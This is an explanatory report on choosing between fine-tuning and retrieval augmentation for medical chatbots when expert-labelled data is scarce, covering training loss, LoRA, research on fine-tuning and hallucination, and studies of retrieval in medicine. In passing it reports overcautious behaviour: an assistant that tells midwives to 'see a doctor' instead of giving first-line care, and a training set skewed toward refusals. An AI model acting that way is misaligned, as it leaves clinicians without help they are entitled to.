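# Fine-tuning or retrieval for medical chatbots when labelled data is scarce

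## What are fine-tuning and retrieval augmentation?

Supervised fine-tuning and retrieval augmentation are two ways of adapting a general-purpose language model to a particular task, such as answering health questions. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on billions of stored numbers called weights. Supervised fine-tuning changes those weights by training the model further on example questions paired with the answers it should give. Retrieval augmentation, usually shortened to RAG, keeps the weights fixed and uses a search program to find passages relevant to each question in a collection of documents (the corpus). The program adds these passages to the prompt, the text the model responds to. The model before either method is applied is called the base model.

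A nurse-midwife might ask when to withhold the next dose of magnesium sulfate. The drug prevents and treats the convulsions of eclampsia, a dangerous complication of high blood pressure in pregnancy, but too much of it can stop a woman's breathing. According to a short passage in a 2017 World Health Organization (WHO) manual, the nurse-midwife should withhold or delay the drug if the woman takes fewer than 16 breaths a minute, if her knee reflexes are absent, or if her urine output has fallen below 30 mL an hour during the last four hours. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) reproduces this passage from the corpus of an offline assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar.

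Even this simple fact depends on which guideline a hospital follows. Jhpiego's *MgSO4 Dosing and Monitoring Checklist* (2017), from an international health non-profit, has the same three criteria as the WHO. The Australian and New Zealand society of obstetric medicine uses a lower threshold. SOMANZ's *Flowchart 6.6 Management of eclampsia* (2024) lists 12 breaths a minute or fewer, for 15 minutes, as a sign of toxicity. Under a protocol from SESLHD, a public health district in Sydney, staff stop the drug when the rate is below 10. These numbers do not strictly conflict, since the Jhpiego checklist covers injections every four hours and the two Australian documents cover a continuous infusion. But a chatbot for one health service has to give that service's number, and fine-tuning and retrieval augmentation get that number into the answer in very different ways.

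### Fine-tuning: changing the weights

Fine-tuning uses labelled examples, each a question paired with an answer that a qualified person has written or checked. Here, an example would be the midwife's question followed by the three criteria in a clinician's words. The training file is plain text with one pair per line. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets a minimum of ten pairs and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Microsoft advises hundreds, if not thousands, in its documentation and warns that ten are too few to have a noticeable effect. OpenAI has since closed its fine-tuning platform to new users, so a team starting now would train a model whose weights are public or use another provider.

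Training is an exercise in prediction. The model receives the question and the answer so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then compares those probabilities with the token the clinician actually wrote. The penalty for a poor prediction is the loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the clinician's answer, $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is all the answer tokens before it. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the same objective with the opposite sign, as a sum of log probabilities to maximise. The sum runs over the answer's tokens only, with the question as context.

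Suppose the model has reached the words "if she is breathing fewer than" and assigns the token "16" a probability of 0.10, perhaps because other thresholds were more common in its original training text. That token adds −ln(0.10), or about 2.3, to the loss. The training program calculates a small change to each weight that would lower the total loss, applies the changes, and moves on to the next batch of examples. If the probability of "16" eventually reaches 0.80, its contribution to the loss falls to about 0.22.

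The formula weights every token equally. In a forty-token answer, the threshold of 16 contributes one term to the sum, and the other thirty-nine terms come from phrasing, order and punctuation. A model could therefore greatly reduce its loss by learning how the clinician writes while still getting the threshold wrong. This is one reason to expect fine-tuning on a small dataset to change a model's writing style more readily than its knowledge.

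An epoch is one complete pass through the training set. With 100 examples in batches of ten, an epoch makes ten updates to the weights, and three epochs make thirty. Each further pass lowers the loss on the training examples, but eventually the model overfits, which means it improves by memorising those examples while its answers to new questions stop improving or get worse. An overfitted model might reproduce the three criteria perfectly when the question matches the one in the training file, then go wrong when a midwife writes that her patient is breathing 14 times a minute and the next dose is due. The risk is greatest with small datasets. Belkhouribchia and Pen (2025) make this point in *Large language models in clinical nutrition* about training that adjusts every weight. Developers usually guard against overfitting by keeping some labelled examples out of training and monitoring the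 model's performance on them. OpenAI's platform saved a copy of the model at the end of each epoch, so that a developer could return to a copy saved before performance declined.

Adjusting every weight of a large model also takes a great deal of computer memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the standard cheap alternative. Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables of numbers, called matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product supplies a correction:

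$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ sets how thin $B$ and $A$ are, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. With $r = 16$, $B$ has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so LoRA trains 131,072, about 0.8% as many as $W$ holds. $B$ starts as all zeros, so at the first step $W'$ equals $W$ and the model behaves exactly like the base model. After training, a developer can add the correction into $W$, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

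Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. In one configuration, the trained part took up 35 megabytes, about one ten-thousandth of the full model. They adapted only the attention matrices, the part of the network that relates each token to the others. The AI company Thinking Machines later reported in *LoRA Without Regret* that applying LoRA to every layer gave clearly better results and matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets.

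LoRA reduces the hardware needed for fine-tuning, but it does not make up for a shortage of labelled examples. Thinking Machines found that it learns about as much from each example as full fine-tuning does. LoRA can also still overfit, despite its small size. Even at rank 1, the lowest possible, it adds about 3 million trainable weights to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. A few hundred short answers come to some tens of thousands of tokens, so LoRA has enough capacity to memorise them.

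### Retrieval: changing the prompt

Retrieval starts from the WHO manual, so nobody has to write answers in advance. A program first splits each document into passages, which it will store and search. The magnesium sulfate passage consists of an opening line about withholding "the drug" and a list of three criteria. A cut after the opening line would leave a list of clinical signs without saying what they are for. The Zanzibar system cuts at headings and copies the chain of headings into each passage. In this passage, only the copied heading identifies the drug as magnesium sulfate.

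In *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency*, Stepanyan and McDermott (2026) tested how long a retrieved passage should be. They cut research articles into pieces of 64 to 2,048 tokens, ran the same queries against each version, and had a large language model (LLM) judge which result was more helpful. Length made almost no difference across all queries combined, but exam-style questions about a single fact did best with pieces of about 128 tokens, while scientific queries did better as the pieces got longer. The midwife's question is about a single fact, and the WHO passage is well under 128 tokens. The choice of corpus mattered more than length. Searching all their sources together beat searching any one source in at least 63% of comparisons. Their corpora were in English and mostly research literature, so the exact figures may not apply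 to a collection of national guidelines.

Next, the program computes an embedding for every passage, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The Zanzibar system uses lists of 768 numbers. When the midwife's question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a list of the same length, and the program measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

$$\cos(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert p \rVert}$$

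A value near 1 means the question and passage are close in meaning, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. This method, called vector search, can match "her breathing is slow, do I still inject?" to a passage about respiratory rate that shares almost no words with it. Keyword search, which is older and simpler, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives a rare word such as "magnesium" more weight than a common one such as "dose". It works well for drug names and abbreviations but fails when the midwife and the guideline use different words for the same thing.

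Many systems combine the two scores. Suppose the midwife asks when to withhold magnesium sulfate, and the system retrieves three passages. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the combined score is a plain average.

| Passage | Keyword score | Vector score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to withhold the maintenance dose of magnesium sulfate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
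| How to prepare the loading dose of magnesium sulfate | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Slow breathing after opioid painkillers | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

Keyword search alone would rank the preparation instructions first because they repeat the drug's name. Vector search alone would rank the opioid passage first because it is about withholding a medicine when breathing slows, although it concerns a different medicine. The passage with the answer comes second on both lists but first when the two scores are averaged. If the keyword score gets more than 60% of the weight, the preparation instructions return to the top, so someone has to choose the weighting, ideally by testing it on real questions. Stepanyan and McDermott left combined search out of their experiments, and the Zanzibar system uses vector search alone.

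The best few passages then go into the prompt with the question and standing instructions. Ren uses the top three. Ren's instructions tell the model to use the passages if they are relevant, to put a passage's number at the end of any sentence that uses it, and never to invent a dose. Each stored passage has a header with its source file and page, so a "[1]" after the breathing threshold can lead the midwife to page 204 of the WHO manual.

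None of this forces the model to copy the 16. It could write 12, a figure from its original training, and still attach "[1]". That would be a failure of faithfulness, the degree to which an answer agrees with its source. The false threshold would be a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. The same instructions also let the model use general medical knowledge when the passages are irrelevant, so a sentence with no citation may come only from the model's weights. The citation lets the midwife check the claim. A fine-tuned model without retrieval has no equivalent, because training leaves no record of which example produced which sentence.

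Retrieval also makes corrections easier. If the health ministry changes the threshold, a team using retrieval replaces one document and recomputes its embeddings. A team that relied on fine-tuning has to find and rewrite every training answer that mentions the old number, then train again. Documents can still disagree, so a corpus that holds both the WHO manual and the Australian flowchart can put both thresholds in one prompt. Ren found 16 cases of conflicting advice in the Zanzibar corpus, including two WHO documents that place the start of active labour at different points.

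### Facts and behaviour

A chatbot that has the right threshold can still be a bad assistant. It might bury the number in six paragraphs, or tell a trained midwife to consult a doctor and say nothing else. Tone, length, when to refuse and when to refer a patient are matters of behaviour. OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy*, another developer guide, uses the same division to recommend retrieval when the model lacks information or has outdated information, and fine-tuning when its format, style or reasoning is inconsistent. The guide compares fine-tuning to sitting an exam after months of classes, and retrieval to sitting it with the textbook open.

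The mix of training examples affects a model's behaviour as much as the content of any one example. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* describes a training set in which 60% of answers are refusals, for a job where only 5% should be. A model trained on that set will refuse far too often. A health team could easily build a similarly skewed set by accident if cautious clinicians ended most of their answers with advice to go to hospital.

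A less obvious problem is a training answer that relies on information missing from the question. For example, a clinician who remembers the real patient might write "since her reflexes are absent, withhold the dose" when reflexes weren't mentioned in the question. Training on such answers teaches the model to make up findings. Disagreement among clinicians is also a problem, because if half of them were trained on a threshold of 16 and half on 12, the fine-tuned model has no consistent number to learn.

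Fine-tuning and retrieval can both affect facts and behaviour. Training on enough examples with the number 16 will shift what a model states as fact, and retrieving a passage from a plainly written manual can make an answer plainer. Rewriting a model's standing instructions can also change its behaviour. With a plain baseline set of instructions, the Zanzibar assistant answered "see a doctor" instead of giving first-line care in 32.7% of 312 test cases written by Kenyan nurses. Ren rewrote the instructions without changing or training the model, and the figure fell to 3.2%. However, the share of answers that an LLM judge rated potentially harmful rose from 12.8% to 15.7%, because a model that gives definite advice more often has more chances to be wrong. Rewriting instructions takes an afternoon and requires labelled examples only for testing, so it makes sense to try it before training anything.

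The two methods can also work together. OpenAI calls them additive, and recommends that teams using both put retrieved passages into the training examples, so that the model trains on the kind of prompt it will later receive. Combining them does not always help, however. OpenAI tested GPT-4, now an old model, on correcting mistakes in Icelandic sentences, and scored it out of 100 for overlap with the right correction. The model scored 70 with three examples in its prompt and 87 after fine-tuning on 1,000. Adding retrieved examples to the fine-tuned model then lowered its score by four points, because the task called for a consistent skill and the extra text in the prompt was mostly a distraction.

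### How to score an answer

Most research on these methods relies on three kinds of measurement. Multiple-choice accuracy is the percentage of exam questions the model answers correctly. Text-overlap scores, such as ROUGE and BLEU, measure how many words or short phrases an answer shares with an expert-written reference answer. Expert ratings are grades that clinicians give to whole answers for qualities such as correctness, completeness and safety.

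These three measures can disagree badly. If the reference answer is "Withhold the drug if the respiratory rate falls below 16", a wrong answer that only changes 16 to 12 matches nine of the ten words, while the correct answer "Do not give it when she breathes fewer than 16 times a minute" matches only the number. OpenAI acknowledges that overlap scores do not closely track human reviewers' judgements and suggests them only as a quick check on whether a change has made any difference. Multiple-choice accuracy measures whether a model can recognise the right threshold in a list, but the midwife will not have a list of options. Clinicians' ratings come closest to measuring what a health service needs to know, but they are the most expensive of the three.

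### Four things a team may lack

A team that says it has little data may be short of any of four things, and the choice of method depends on which.

A team building a medical chatbot may lack expert answers, the labelled examples that fine-tuning learns from. Retrieval can run without them. Some teams have a language model write training examples, known as synthetic data, but someone still has to check whether they are correct.

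Retrieval can only draw on documents in its collection, so it cannot supply a local protocol that exists only as a photocopy on a ward wall or that nobody has written down. For 3.5% of the Kenyan test questions, none of seven search methods found anything relevant in the Zanzibar corpus, even though it contains 87 guideline documents. A clinician who knows such a protocol could write it into training answers, but typing it up as a document would take less work and give colleagues something they can correct.

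The base model's training data may lack text in the users' language, which can hurt both fine-tuning and retrieval. A model trained on little Swahili may write it poorly whatever passages the prompt contains, and an embedding model with the same gap may fail to match a Swahili question to an English guideline. Fine-tuning could improve the model's Swahili, but it would require example answers in Swahili, which are even scarcer than labelled medical data in general.

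Finally, both methods need expert time for testing, which is also scarce. A retrieval system with no training examples still needs clinicians to judge whether its answers are safe. Ren withdrew a bilingual English and Swahili prompt because it had not been evaluated in Swahili, and no clinician had yet reviewed the English answers either. A team that wants to fine-tune has to divide its checked answers between training and testing. If its clinicians can produce 120 checked answers and it sets 40 aside for testing, 80 remain for training.

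## What can a model learn from a few hundred expert answers?

A few hundred expert answers can change how a model behaves, but they are a poor way to teach it new facts. During fine-tuning, a model learns unfamiliar facts slowly, and once it has learned them, it starts to make mistakes on some questions it used to answer correctly. Most of the evidence comes from trivia questions and invented biographies, though two research groups have trained models on medical material.

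### Facts the model has and facts it lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment behind most later work, reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They wanted to train PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on different mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar facts, so they first had to find out which facts were familiar to it. They took questions with short answers from a public database, such as "Where is Paris located?", and put each one to the model in ten prompts, each with a different set of four worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's top answer and drew 16 more answers with some randomness.

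A fact counted as HighlyKnown if the top answer was right all ten times, MaybeKnown if it was right only some of the time, and WeaklyKnown if only the random draws produced the right answer. Facts for which all 170 answers were wrong counted as Unknown, and these made up 36% of the questions. A health team could run the same check on its own labelled examples. If the base model gives 16 breaths a minute under every prompt, the clinician's answer about magnesium sulfate repeats a fact the model already has, but if the model never gives 16, the answer would have to add a fact the model lacks.

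Gekhman and colleagues then trained copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested them on questions that were in none of the sets. The Unknown facts went in much more slowly. The model did best on new questions after five to ten epochs, when it could reproduce most of the Known training answers but only a few of the Unknown ones. Up to that point the Unknown examples were close to harmless, and taking them out hardly changed the score. The harm came with longer training. After 50 epochs the model could reproduce every training answer, and it did worse on new questions the more Unknown facts it had been made to learn. A simple formula describes the relationship well:

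$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown training examples that the model can reproduce. Learning Unknown examples equal to a tenth of the training set lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, while learning as many Known examples raises it by about 0.7. A model trained only on Unknown examples still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the best stopping point, but 55.8% after 50 epochs.

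MaybeKnown examples were the most useful for training. A model trained only on these scored 43.6% overall, against 40.5% for one trained only on HighlyKnown facts. So fine-tuning affects what a model gets right mostly by helping it produce facts it could already recall some of the time.

### Two stages of training

Gekhman and colleagues tested one model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on three open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and after each epoch tested it on HighlyKnown facts held out of training. They call a wrong answer to one of these held-out facts a hallucination, which is narrower than the usual sense because it covers only questions the model could answer before fine-tuning.

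In the first epoch or two, the smallest model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. It then began to learn the Unknown facts, and held-out accuracy fell by about 15 points, levelling off only when few Unknown facts were left to learn. The two larger models ended 11 to 12 points below a control trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell more on facts the models knew less securely. In the smallest model, it dropped from about 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown facts.

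When the Unknown facts were removed and everything else was kept the same, the control model's accuracy on the held-out facts stayed near 96% to the end of training, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the drop in accuracy. The one exception, reported in an appendix, was WeaklyKnown facts, where the control model's accuracy fell from around 15% to 4 or 5%, lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. Training a model only on facts it answers confidently may make it harder for the model to recall facts it knows only weakly, which could matter for rare diseases.

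### Why new facts damage old ones

Kaplan and colleagues also invented places and taught the smallest model which country each was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly, but its score on real places fell 10.3 points after it learned 10,000 realistic names and 2.1 points after it learned 10,000 codes. With a million invented places, the score fell 39 points for names and about 4 for codes.

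Their explanation is that a model stores a fact as a link between its internal representation of the subject and the answer. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" makes "Greece" more likely for every subject with a similar representation, including Milan. The chance of losing an old fact then depends on four things:

$$\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right)$$

The function $g$ falls as the quantity in brackets rises. The margin $m$ is the right answer's lead over its nearest rival before fine-tuning, $\eta$ is the learning rate (the training step size), and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the representation. $S$ is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. The formula predicts which facts are most at risk, but not exact percentages.

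This is partly good news for a clinic with 300 answers, since $S$ grows with the number of new facts and 300 is far below 8,000. But medical facts overlap a lot. Drug names share stems, and one guideline may give a dozen thresholds for the same few vital signs. Kaplan and colleagues did not test medical facts, so we can only guess how much this overlap cancels the advantage of a small set.

A badly mixed small set can also make a model less accurate on facts it has already learned. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained a model on the biographies of 2,000 invented people, covering birth year, death year, university and field of study. They then fine-tuned it on questions about these topics, but the questions on one topic, such as universities, were only about people who weren't in the biographies. Its accuracy on the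 universities of the original people fell by more than half. Accuracy declined gently at first when they replaced only a small share of the university questions with ones about unfamiliar people, but a similarly small number of these questions did severe damage when they removed the university questions about familiar people. Twenty answers about a new local dosing rule may therefore be riskier in a training set with no other dosing answers than in one with plenty of familiar ones.

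Dang and colleagues traced the errors to the model's attention. After training on unfamiliar people, the model gave less weight to the person's name and more to the words around it. The errors spread most to questions with similar wording, regardless of meaning. They could spread the same way in a chatbot trained on hundreds of questions that begin "What is the dose of".

The order of events is less settled than the damage itself. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. The models first learned general patterns, such as which universities are common. Their scores then hit a long plateau while they formed the internal circuits needed for recall, and they learned facts about individuals only after that. As soon as the models could recall people in their training data, they also began to hallucinate,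 giving confident answers about people who weren't in it.

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned such a model on new people, its recall of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Stopping early avoided most of the damage in the two trivia experiments, where it came late, but would not have helped here. The model had only 44 million weights, not counting its vocabulary, and was trained only on biographies, so what it had learned may have been unusually easy to overwrite. Still, a team should test its model on old facts from the first epoch rather than assume that a short run is safe.

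### Ways to protect what the model already has

Stopping early is the cheapest protection, and removing Unknown examples from the training set is the next cheapest. Both give up on teaching the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues looked for methods that would keep the old facts and, where wanted, add the new ones. These are their results for the smallest model:

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out old facts correct |
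|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known facts only | none in training | 95.8% |

Self-distillation did best at both jobs. The researchers trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it picked up the format, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained on the full mixture with an extra term in the loss:

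$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{distill}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from the frozen copy's, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The model can still learn that Bergadena is in Greece, but the loss increases if its other predictions change. Held-out accuracy ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 under ordinary fine-tuning.

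When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model learned the format but almost none of the new facts, so this method suits a team that wants to change only the model's behaviour. Two of the paper's appendices are inconsistent about whether training the whole attention block is enough, but the published figures show that it was. LoRA helped much less. They applied it to every layer, and restricting it to the attention layers might protect old facts better but teach the model fewer new ones.

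The effect was milder on more typical training data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 general instructions and responses, in which facts appear only in passing. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on old facts ended 7.4 points below the highest level in any run, but only 2.6 points below where it started. With self-distillation and with attention-only training, it ended above where it started. An LLM judge preferred the answers of all three trained models to those of the base model, by the smallest margin for attention-only training.

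Dang and colleagues' simpler fix was to save some familiar facts for the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, the model did nearly as well on familiar people as one trained on familiar facts throughout. Even 5% helped substantially, and mixing the same examples in at random worked less well. For a health team, this would mean ending training with medical questions that the base model already answers correctly, which are easy to find with the sorting test.

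Another option is to use the Unknown examples to teach the model to say when it doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half Unknown and replaced every Unknown answer with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the model trained on the real answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. Training on "I don't know" therefore reduced correct answers from 43 to about 36 per 100 questions, but it also reduced wrong answers from 57 to about 22. That trade may well be worthwhile for a chatbot that can pass questions to a nurse.

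### Learning a guideline and using it

None of these experiments involved a medical guideline. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) did use medical guidance in an older benchmark, *FineTuneBench*, but they tested commercial models that OpenAI and Google have long since replaced. They collected 125 recent changes to medical guidance and, for each model, picked 50 where its answer did not yet match the new guidance. They trained the model on a direct question about each change for up to 20 epochs, then tested it with a short patient case that depended on the same change.

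The three OpenAI models averaged 40% on the patient cases. GPT-4o mini did best, with 96% on the training questions and 54% on the cases. The larger GPT-4o managed 72% and 30%. Google's two Gemini 1.5 models could not reliably repeat even the training answers, and neither got more than 22% of the cases right. (The 19% in the paper's abstract averages these medical results with much worse ones on changes to programming code.)

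For example, the age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, had risen from 60 to 75 for adults with no other conditions. After training, GPT-4o gave 75 when asked for the threshold. But when asked about a healthy woman of 72, it recommended the vaccine and cited the old threshold of 60. Training had changed its answer to the direct question without changing the rule it applied to a patient. A team that tested its chatbot only on questions worded like those in the training file would have missed this error.

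Wu and colleagues changed only the number of epochs from the default settings and used one wording per fact. More varied wording might have helped. Zucchet and colleagues note that a model needs to be trained on enough different phrasings of a fact to learn the fact and not just the sentence. Clinicians are unlikely to write the same rule in dozens of ways, which is one reason developers use machine-written examples.

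### How many examples are enough?

When fine-tuning teaches behaviour, the gains seem to begin below a hundred examples and level off in the hundreds. The clearest evidence of this comes from market research, where Timoshenko, Mao and Hauser (2026), in *Transforming the Voice of the Customer*, trained models to read a product review and state the need behind it in the style of a professional analyst. Quality rose steadily from 75 examples to 600, then stopped rising. They measured quality with a separate program trained to imitate professional reviewers' ratings. Examples from four kinds of product worked as well as examples from ten, and a fine-tuned model with 0.6 billion weights did about as well as one with 14 billion.

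In this task, the source text is in the prompt and the model only has to rewrite it in a particular way. This is closer to turning a retrieved guideline passage into a plain answer for a patient than to answering from memory. The mix of training examples still mattered. Some reviews contained no customer need, so the correct response was empty. The model missed real needs when trained on too many of these reviews and made up needs when trained on too few. The researchers settled on 47 of these, out of nearly 12,000 available.

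With smaller datasets, the result depends heavily on the base model. Walsh, Mamidanna and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting*, had 148 short student answers that experts had marked for understanding of particular ideas. They fine-tuned two models and scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of answers credited by the model that deserved credit) and recall (the share of deserving answers that the model credited). GPT-4o mini rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.17, reached at most 0.41 with these examples, after six epochs, and was getting worse by nine. It reached 0.65 only when the researchers added a thousand machine-written examples.

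Even the successful fine-tuning of GPT-4o mini had mixed results. The model found 74% of the answers that deserved credit, up from 55%, but its precision fell from 94% to 75% and its overall accuracy from 81% to 79%. It gave credit more often, including to more answers that didn't deserve it. Whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake does more harm, and in a chatbot that decides who needs urgent care, missing an urgent case is very different from flagging one that isn't urgent.

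Neither study is medical, so 600 is only a rough guide. A study of postoperative questions used 450 training pairs, a number at which the market-research curve was still rising. A team can plot its own curve by training on a quarter, half and all of its examples, and scoring each version on the same held-back questions. If the last doubling makes no difference, the clinicians' time is better spent on testing. With only 80 training answers, the team would be near the bottom of the market-research curve and should probably expect a change in format and tone at most.

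### Losing general skills and getting them back

A fine-tuned model can lose skills as well as facts. Timoshenko and colleagues asked their model how many customer needs a team would work on if it had found 24 in reviews of shaving products and wanted to work on a third of them. The base model answered eight. The fine-tuned model replied "Able to prioritize the most important customer needs". Around 1,200 examples had been enough to make it treat every input as a review. The researchers regard this as harmless in a tool with a single job, but a health chatbot has to do more than one thing.

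In *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?*, Cho, Zhang and Chunara (2026) measured this kind of loss after clinical training. Their test, ClinPivot, describes a patient whose disease has an obvious treatment, then adds a detail, such as an allergy or another medicine, that may rule the treatment out. The model must choose from a list of drugs. The researchers trained Qwen-3-8B, an open model, on 17,985 such cases. They then repeated the training with replay, mixing in an equal number of general text and reasoning examples from a public collection.

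| Version of the model | Treatment decisions | Following instructions | Average of six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.5% | 74.6% | 66.1% |
| Clinical cases only | 70.9% | 66.7% | 59.8% |
| Clinical cases with replay | 70.1% | 72.9% | 64.9% |

After the clinical training, the model avoided the ruled-out drug 62% of the time, up from 41%. No disease in the test had appeared in training, so the model could not have remembered the answers for those diseases and had learned to apply a constraint. The form of the examples also mattered. When the researchers presented overlapping facts about diseases and drugs as plain questions and answers, the model's medical exam score rose by two points, but its treatment decisions did not improve.

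But training on the clinical cases also lowered the model's scores by about eight points on following instructions and six on the general tests, which include school mathematics and common sense. Replay recovered most of both losses and lowered the score on treatment decisions by less than one point. Replay doesn't always work so well. When Zucchet and colleagues mixed old biographies into their fine-tuning data, the model did better in the end, but the sudden early loss still happened.

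Cho and colleagues built their cases automatically from a database of diseases and drugs, so the correct answers are not clinicians' recommendations, and there were far more of them than any clinic could write. Training on a few hundred examples updates the weights fewer times and perhaps causes less forgetting. Replay is still an easy precaution, since a team with 300 expert answers could add 300 general examples from a public dataset without using any clinician's time. It matters most for a team that also plans to use retrieval, because a model that has become worse at following instructions is more likely to fail to use the retrieved passages, leave out citations or invent a dose, even when instructed otherwise.

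## When does retrieved text improve a medical answer?

Retrieved text improves a medical answer when it contains information the model lacks and the model uses it. The search may miss the right passage, the model may fail to use it, or an irrelevant passage may cause a mistake the model would not otherwise have made. On exam questions and common patient questions, these failures cancel much of the benefit, and for the strongest models they can outweigh it.

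*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) examines the same answers for all three kinds of failure. The researchers took 100 questions that patients had asked doctors on an online consultation platform and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval, giving 800 answers. The search covered 23.9 million research articles, medical textbooks, Wikipedia and 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines, and each model received the 16 highest-ranked passages. The researchers deliberately chose a typical design after surveying 35 published medical systems.

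To judge whether a passage was useful, they split an expert's answer to each question into single facts and kept those that an adequate answer has to contain, which they call must-have statements. For the midwife's question about magnesium sulfate, "withhold the dose if she takes fewer than 16 breaths a minute" would be one. The 200 questions had 1,924 must-have statements, about ten each. Nine medical students compared the passages and citations with these statements. Nine residents and clinical fellows checked the answers without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval. The 18 experts made 80,482 annotations.

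### The search misses the passage

A passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one must-have statement, even partly. Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages were relevant. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was. On average, the 16 passages for a question together covered 40.7% of its must-have statements.

Retrieved passages covered 54% of must-have statements for patient questions, but only 28% for exam questions. An exam question usually describes a patient without naming the disease. The passage needed to answer it may be about that unnamed disease, so its embedding may not be close to the question's. Retrieving more passages raised coverage only slowly and added more irrelevant text.

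Fensore, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues (2025) had even worse search results in *Does Domain-Specific Retrieval Augmented Generation Help LLMs Answer Consumer Health Questions?*. For questions from the US institute for diabetes, digestive and kidney diseases, only 15% of the top five passages were relevant, which is less than one per question on average. All four open models they tested did better without retrieval on text-overlap scores and in qualitative assessments, although the versions with retrieval were competitive on agreement with scientific consensus and on avoiding harm. Because the search was so poor, the result is weak evidence of how well the models could have used good passages.

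### The model leaves the passage unused

In the Kim study, GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it received, and Llama-3.1-8B cited 27%. The researchers then compared how fully each model covered the must-have statements with and without retrieval, according to what had happened to the supporting passage:

| Supporting passage | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
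|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

The last row is the most worrying because it shows that when the search failed, Llama left out facts it had included when answering from memory. The passages seem to have guided what it included. If the midwife's search returned only the instructions for preparing magnesium sulfate, a model might describe the preparation well but omit the warning about breathing that it would otherwise have given. These are associations, since a model can use a passage without citing it, but they fit a common experience with chatbots that are given documents.

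A much broader study, *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026), attributes retrieval's limited benefit mostly to how models use evidence. It tested five open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of medical questions, with four search methods and four corpora. Retrieval usually changed scores by no more than one or two points. On questions with written answers, the largest average gain was 1.18 points of ROUGE-L, a text-overlap score. On multiple-choice questions, retrieval often lowered the smaller models' scores, and Mistral-7B's score fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending on the corpus. Retrieving posts from Yahoo Answers worked about as well as retrieving research abstracts.

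The small ROUGE gains warrant some caution, because ROUGE measures word overlap and can miss a wrong threshold in an answer. Some of the multiple-choice baselines also look high. Llama-3.1-8B scored 84% without retrieval on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, but Kim and colleagues measured 67% for the same model on a sample of those questions.

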